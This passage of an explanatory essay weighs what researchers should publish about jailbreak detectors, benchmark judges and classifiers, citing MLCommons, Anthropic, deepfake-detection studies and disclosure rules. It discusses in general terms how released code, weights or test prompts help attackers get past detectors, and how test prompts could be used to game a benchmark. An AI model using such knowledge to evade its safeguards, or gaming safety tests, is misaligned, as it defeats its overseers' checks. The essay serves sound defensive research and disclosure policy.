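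Yin and colleagues redact parts of the harmful replies that jailbreaks drew from the chat model, both in the released files and in the paper's examples. This keeps the release from spreading dangerous instructions, and other researchers lose little because they can still see how the test worked. Redaction doesn't make the detector harder to get past. They concede that risk separately, saying that a clearer account of how defences fail may help future attackers reason about the defences' weaknesses, but they believe that the value to defenders is greater.

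So a statement that "harmful content has been redacted" can be true and still leave the critics' main worry untouched.

### The MLCommons release controls

MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI systems, starts from a more cautious position. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) measured how eight open-weight models responded to 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The benchmark tests chat models, but it relies on an automated judge of their replies, and releasing that judge raises many of the same questions as releasing a detector.

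Maple and colleagues reject complete openness as the default. They ask how severe a weakness is, whether it transfers to other systems, whether attackers can exploit it on a large scale, whether anyone can patch it, and what later consequences are likely.

These considerations can conflict for the invented probe. If the jailbreaks it misses rarely get past other detectors, transferability is low, which favours publishing them. But if hundreds of companies run a downloaded copy of the probe, patching will be slow, which favours withholding those jailbreaks. The list of questions includes no rule for weighing one answer against another, so two careful teams could still reach different decisions.

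Maple and colleagues publish the judge's stages, scoring rules and measured error rates. They reserve its component models, instructions, thresholds and method of combining verdicts for authorised reviewers. They also withhold the exact jailbreaks and the code that produces them. Outsiders can learn how often the judge is wrong, but would have trouble tuning a model to get favourable verdicts from it.

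That last point is a separate reason for secrecy, because a company could train its model on the published test prompts and score better without making the model much safer. This is a good reason to withhold test prompts, but it doesn't apply directly to a detector, which is meant to stop attackers rather than compare companies' models.

Nobody can take back a published result, so Maple and colleagues judged each release by its worst realistic harm instead of its typical harm. This is stricter than comparing expected harm with expected benefit. It makes sense for information that could contribute to a mass-casualty weapon, because one successful attack could outweigh thousands of harmless uses. But the same rule might stop useful research on a probe that protects a shop's help page because of an outcome that almost certainly won't happen.

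Their decisions also depend on who needs the information. For weapons capable of mass harm, they expect to publish nothing more detailed than results averaged over all the models. They gave child sexual exploitation equal scrutiny, but child-safety experts told them that results for each model would help organisations that respond to such abuse. They now expect to publish those results in later versions.

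The figures have been withheld so far because they aren't accurate enough. The judge's error rate is above its target, and there are only 24 original requests for each type of harm. A wrong figure could damage a developer's reputation or lead a buyer to choose the less safe model, whether or not any attacker reads it.

Authorised auditors and researchers can examine the full evidence under controlled conditions. So far this has included a review of the attack code by a consortium member. Such a review can catch mistakes, but a member is less independent than a sceptical outsider.

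### What Anthropic describes and what it keeps

Anthropic's papers on Constitutional Classifiers are very detailed technically. Sharma and colleagues omit some details for security, but they publish the formula used to train the output classifier, the false-alarm limits used to set the thresholds, example constitutions, and templates for the classifiers' instructions. They also told the outside testers how the system was arranged, so the results didn't depend on keeping that arrangement secret.

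Cunningham and colleagues even give the formula that combines the two scores in their later system:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The numbers are precise, but an attacker can't calculate either score without Claude's activations and the fine-tuned classifier, and Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights. Another developer can use the formula as a starting point for a similar system, so publishing it probably helps defenders more than attackers.

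The paper also reports that testers found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts against the previous generation of the system, and one in about 198,000 attempts against the newest. These figures give readers some idea of how well the system resists attack without revealing the successful jailbreaks.

These figures are less conclusive than they look. If the number of discoveries varied only by chance, a standard 95% interval around one discovery would extend to about 5.6. At that upper limit, the new system's rate would be worse than the old one's 13 in 695,000. One drawback of withholding the weights is that outsiders can't settle the question by repeating the test on their own copy.

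Cunningham and colleagues describe two classes of attack that got past the earlier system and illustrate each, so the paper doesn't satisfy premise 2, that it contains no attack instructions. The same paper presents a new design intended to address these weaknesses.

### The deepfake detection dilemma

People who build detectors for deepfakes (images, audio or video that AI has made or altered) faced the question of who should have access before most jailbreak researchers did. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) write in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* that the more accessible a detector becomes, the more easily people can get around it.

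They consulted ten people in three one-hour workshops, then gave them three weeks to review the initial ideas. Three worked in research and development at media organisations, two were machine-learning researchers, three worked on products or policy at large technology companies, and two were experts on human rights and misinformation. The group discussed invented characters, from a school bully with a phone app to the technical head of a state propaganda unit, to work out who could exploit each kind of access.

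Leibowicz and colleagues distinguish five levels of exposure:

| Access | What outsiders get | What they conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model in public | The design and the weights | Any determined attacker can learn to hide what it looks for |
| Open queries | Nearly unlimited verdicts | Determined attackers will eventually get past it |
| Untrained model in public | The design without the weights | Attackers need far more skill, data and computing |
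| Controlled service | Verdicts for approved users | Trusted groups can share results at little cost to the detector |
| Private use | Nothing, not even knowledge that it exists | It still does badly on kinds of fake it never trained on |

The order makes sense for large neural networks but less sense for a linear probe. If the probe's training data is public and the chat model is open, the third row is nearly the same as the first.

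A Facebook-funded competition supports the conclusion in the last row. One detector was right about 83% of the time on videos Facebook made for the contest, but only about 57% of the time on videos from real users. The best detector on users' videos was right about 65% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Nobody had made the users' videos to defeat the detectors, so secrecy could not have prevented the drop in accuracy.

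Leibowicz and colleagues conclude that no single level of exposure is best and recommend "goldilocks exposure", neither too much nor too little. If developers share too little, fewer researchers work on detection and most defenders miss the latest improvements. They suggest keeping the strongest detectors within a small trusted group and having organisations that support journalists offer weaker versions with limits on use. These organisations could send an especially dangerous video to a stronger detector.

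This advice came from informed discussion rather than an experiment comparing the options. It also fits some jailbreak detectors better than others. A journalist checking a video that could have come from anywhere needs access to a detector, whereas a chatbot's users benefit from its detector without having access to it. The dilemma is therefore mild for a company protecting its own product, but much more serious for a small company that can't build a detector or a researcher who wants to test one.

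Chatbot operators also have less freedom than video platforms to hide a detector's verdicts. Leibowicz and colleagues point out that a video's maker learns more from immediate removal than from a delayed response, and learns nothing if the platform only counts fakes. A platform can sometimes wait before acting, but a chatbot operator has to block a dangerous answer before the user receives it. The operator can still delay suspending the account.

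Google widened access to SynthID Detector in stages. The tool looks for an invisible watermark that Google's AI products add to their output. In May 2025, Google opened it to early testers and offered a waiting list to journalists, media professionals and researchers. That November, Google let users of the Gemini app check images for the watermark. Deliberate marks, which Leibowicz and colleagues had recommended, are easier to look for than accidental traces. Jailbreak detectors can't rely on such marks, because people who write jailbreaks have no reason to label them.

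### When a deployed detector fails

When a paper reveals a weakness in a detector already in use, its authors have to decide when to publish as well as what to include. In coordinated disclosure, they privately warn whoever can fix the problem and agree with them on when to publish. They would warn the company about a flaw in its own detector, and the developer and any operators they can identify about a flaw in a released guard model.

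Security researchers have fairly settled deadlines for disclosing software flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to issue a fix. If the fix arrives in time, the team usually gives users another 30 days to install it before publishing the technical details.

A deadline works less well when the fix requires a different kind of detector. Retraining may leave the weakness in place, as it did in the tests of JBShield. Operators can still reduce the danger in the meantime, for example by adding another check or removing a dangerous capability from the product. Authors should give them time to do that, but should not wait indefinitely for a complete repair.

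Private warnings also fail to reach everyone. Suppose 500 companies run a downloaded guard model, but its developer knows how to contact only 100 of them. Every 30 days, half of the warned companies that are still exposed add another check. After 90 days, about 12 of the 100 are still exposed, along with all 400 companies that were never warned. Waiting a year would protect almost all of the warned companies but none of the others.

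The authors could deal with this by publishing in two stages. An early public notice would name the detector, give its miss rate in broad terms and recommend a second check. The examples and code would follow later, if at all. Project Zero began trying something similar in July 2025. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it announces which product is affected and when the disclosure deadline expires, but gives no technical details.

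An early notice still tells attackers where to look. That risk is probably worth taking when many operators are hard to reach and the weakness took skill to find, but less so when anyone could find it in a few minutes with public jailbreaks. By this reasoning, Biswas had a fair case for treating his paper as the warning, since the detectors he tested were freely available, though he could still have delayed publishing the working attack.

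Maple and colleagues similarly recommend telling developers the general cause of a failure and which protection it affects, while keeping the exact test prompts secret. The MLCommons team circulated its preliminary results and disclosure plan to working group members and outside experts before publication. All eight models had public weights, so their providers could block publication only if a licence or terms of use prohibited such tests, and none did.

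### Rules on sharing and redaction

Academic conferences increasingly push authors towards openness. USENIX Security, one of the main computer security conferences, required papers for its 2026 meeting to include an appendix on ethics and another on open science. The open science appendix had to list the artefacts reviewers needed to evaluate the paper and explain why any were unavailable.

The DoubtProbe paper has appendices on both subjects. Its open science appendix links to the code and explains what is missing, such as access keys and models that Yin and colleagues have no right to redistribute. An appendix like this makes authors account for each artefact separately, which a sentence about "minimal risk" does not. But it can also make withholding look like a failure that needs an excuse, so reviewers have to accept the risk of helping attackers evade detection as a possible reason.

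Rules for the companies that build the most capable models allow more secrecy. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act, asks these companies to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. The summaries can omit details that would undermine the companies' safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but the EU's AI Office receives fuller versions.

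California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires companies to publish safety documents but lets them make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Companies must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Neither set of rules covers how a university team should publish a jailbreak detector, but the Californian requirement is a useful model. Sharma and colleagues give a reason in a footnote for withholding details, but don't say what kind of details. A sentence such as "we withhold the training examples and the exact thresholds" would show other researchers which claims they can't check, and would hardly help an attacker.

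### Two risk statements for the invented probe

A weak statement for the invented probe might read:

> This work is defensive. Our probe detects jailbreaks and does not generate harmful text, and we introduce no new attacks. We therefore believe the risk of misuse is minimal and the benefits outweigh it.

Every factual claim in it could be true, but it doesn't mention what the authors released or anyone who might try to get past the probe.

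For a better statement, suppose the authors trained the probe on both public and private jailbreaks, then tested what each part of the release adds:

> The people most likely to gain from this paper are attackers who can adapt published code but could not have designed the probe. The code would let them train a similar probe on public data and test jailbreaks in private. In our tests on a demonstration chatbot, testers without the paper got 100 of 1,000 attempts past our probe. Equally skilled testers with the paper and code got 150 past, and a third group, who also had our weights, got 400 past. We did not measure how many of these attempts drew useful harmful answers. We are releasing the method, the code and the miss rate for each type of jailbreak. We are withholding the weights, our private training examples and the list of jailbreaks that the probe missed. Other teams therefore cannot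 reproduce our exact results, but they can apply to test the probe through a monitored service. We know of no product that uses the probe, and we expect the release to help companies that host this chat model and have no detector of their own. We would have withheld the code if testers with only the paper and code had got more than 250 attempts past. We will close the service if we find from its logs that people are using it to prepare attacks. We will release the weights if other teams can train probes that help attackers just as much, because withholding ours would then no longer protect anyone.

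The published parts raise the testers' success rate from 10% to 15%, while adding the weights would raise it to 40%. The authors can therefore justify releasing those parts and withholding the weights. If every attempt were independent, sampling error alone would put the true increase from the published parts between about 2 and 8 points. The real uncertainty is larger because attempts by the same tester are similar, and the most skilled attackers may be nothing like the testers.

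A small research group may not be able to afford three teams of testers. It could run fewer attempts, or say that it has no measurement and explain its estimate. Readers could still challenge specific details, such as the limit of 250 or the assumption that no product uses the probe.

Some conditions in the statement are easier to act on than others. The authors can close the service at any time and release the weights later. But they can't take back the code once people have downloaded it, so they have to run the test that could change their minds about the code before they publish.
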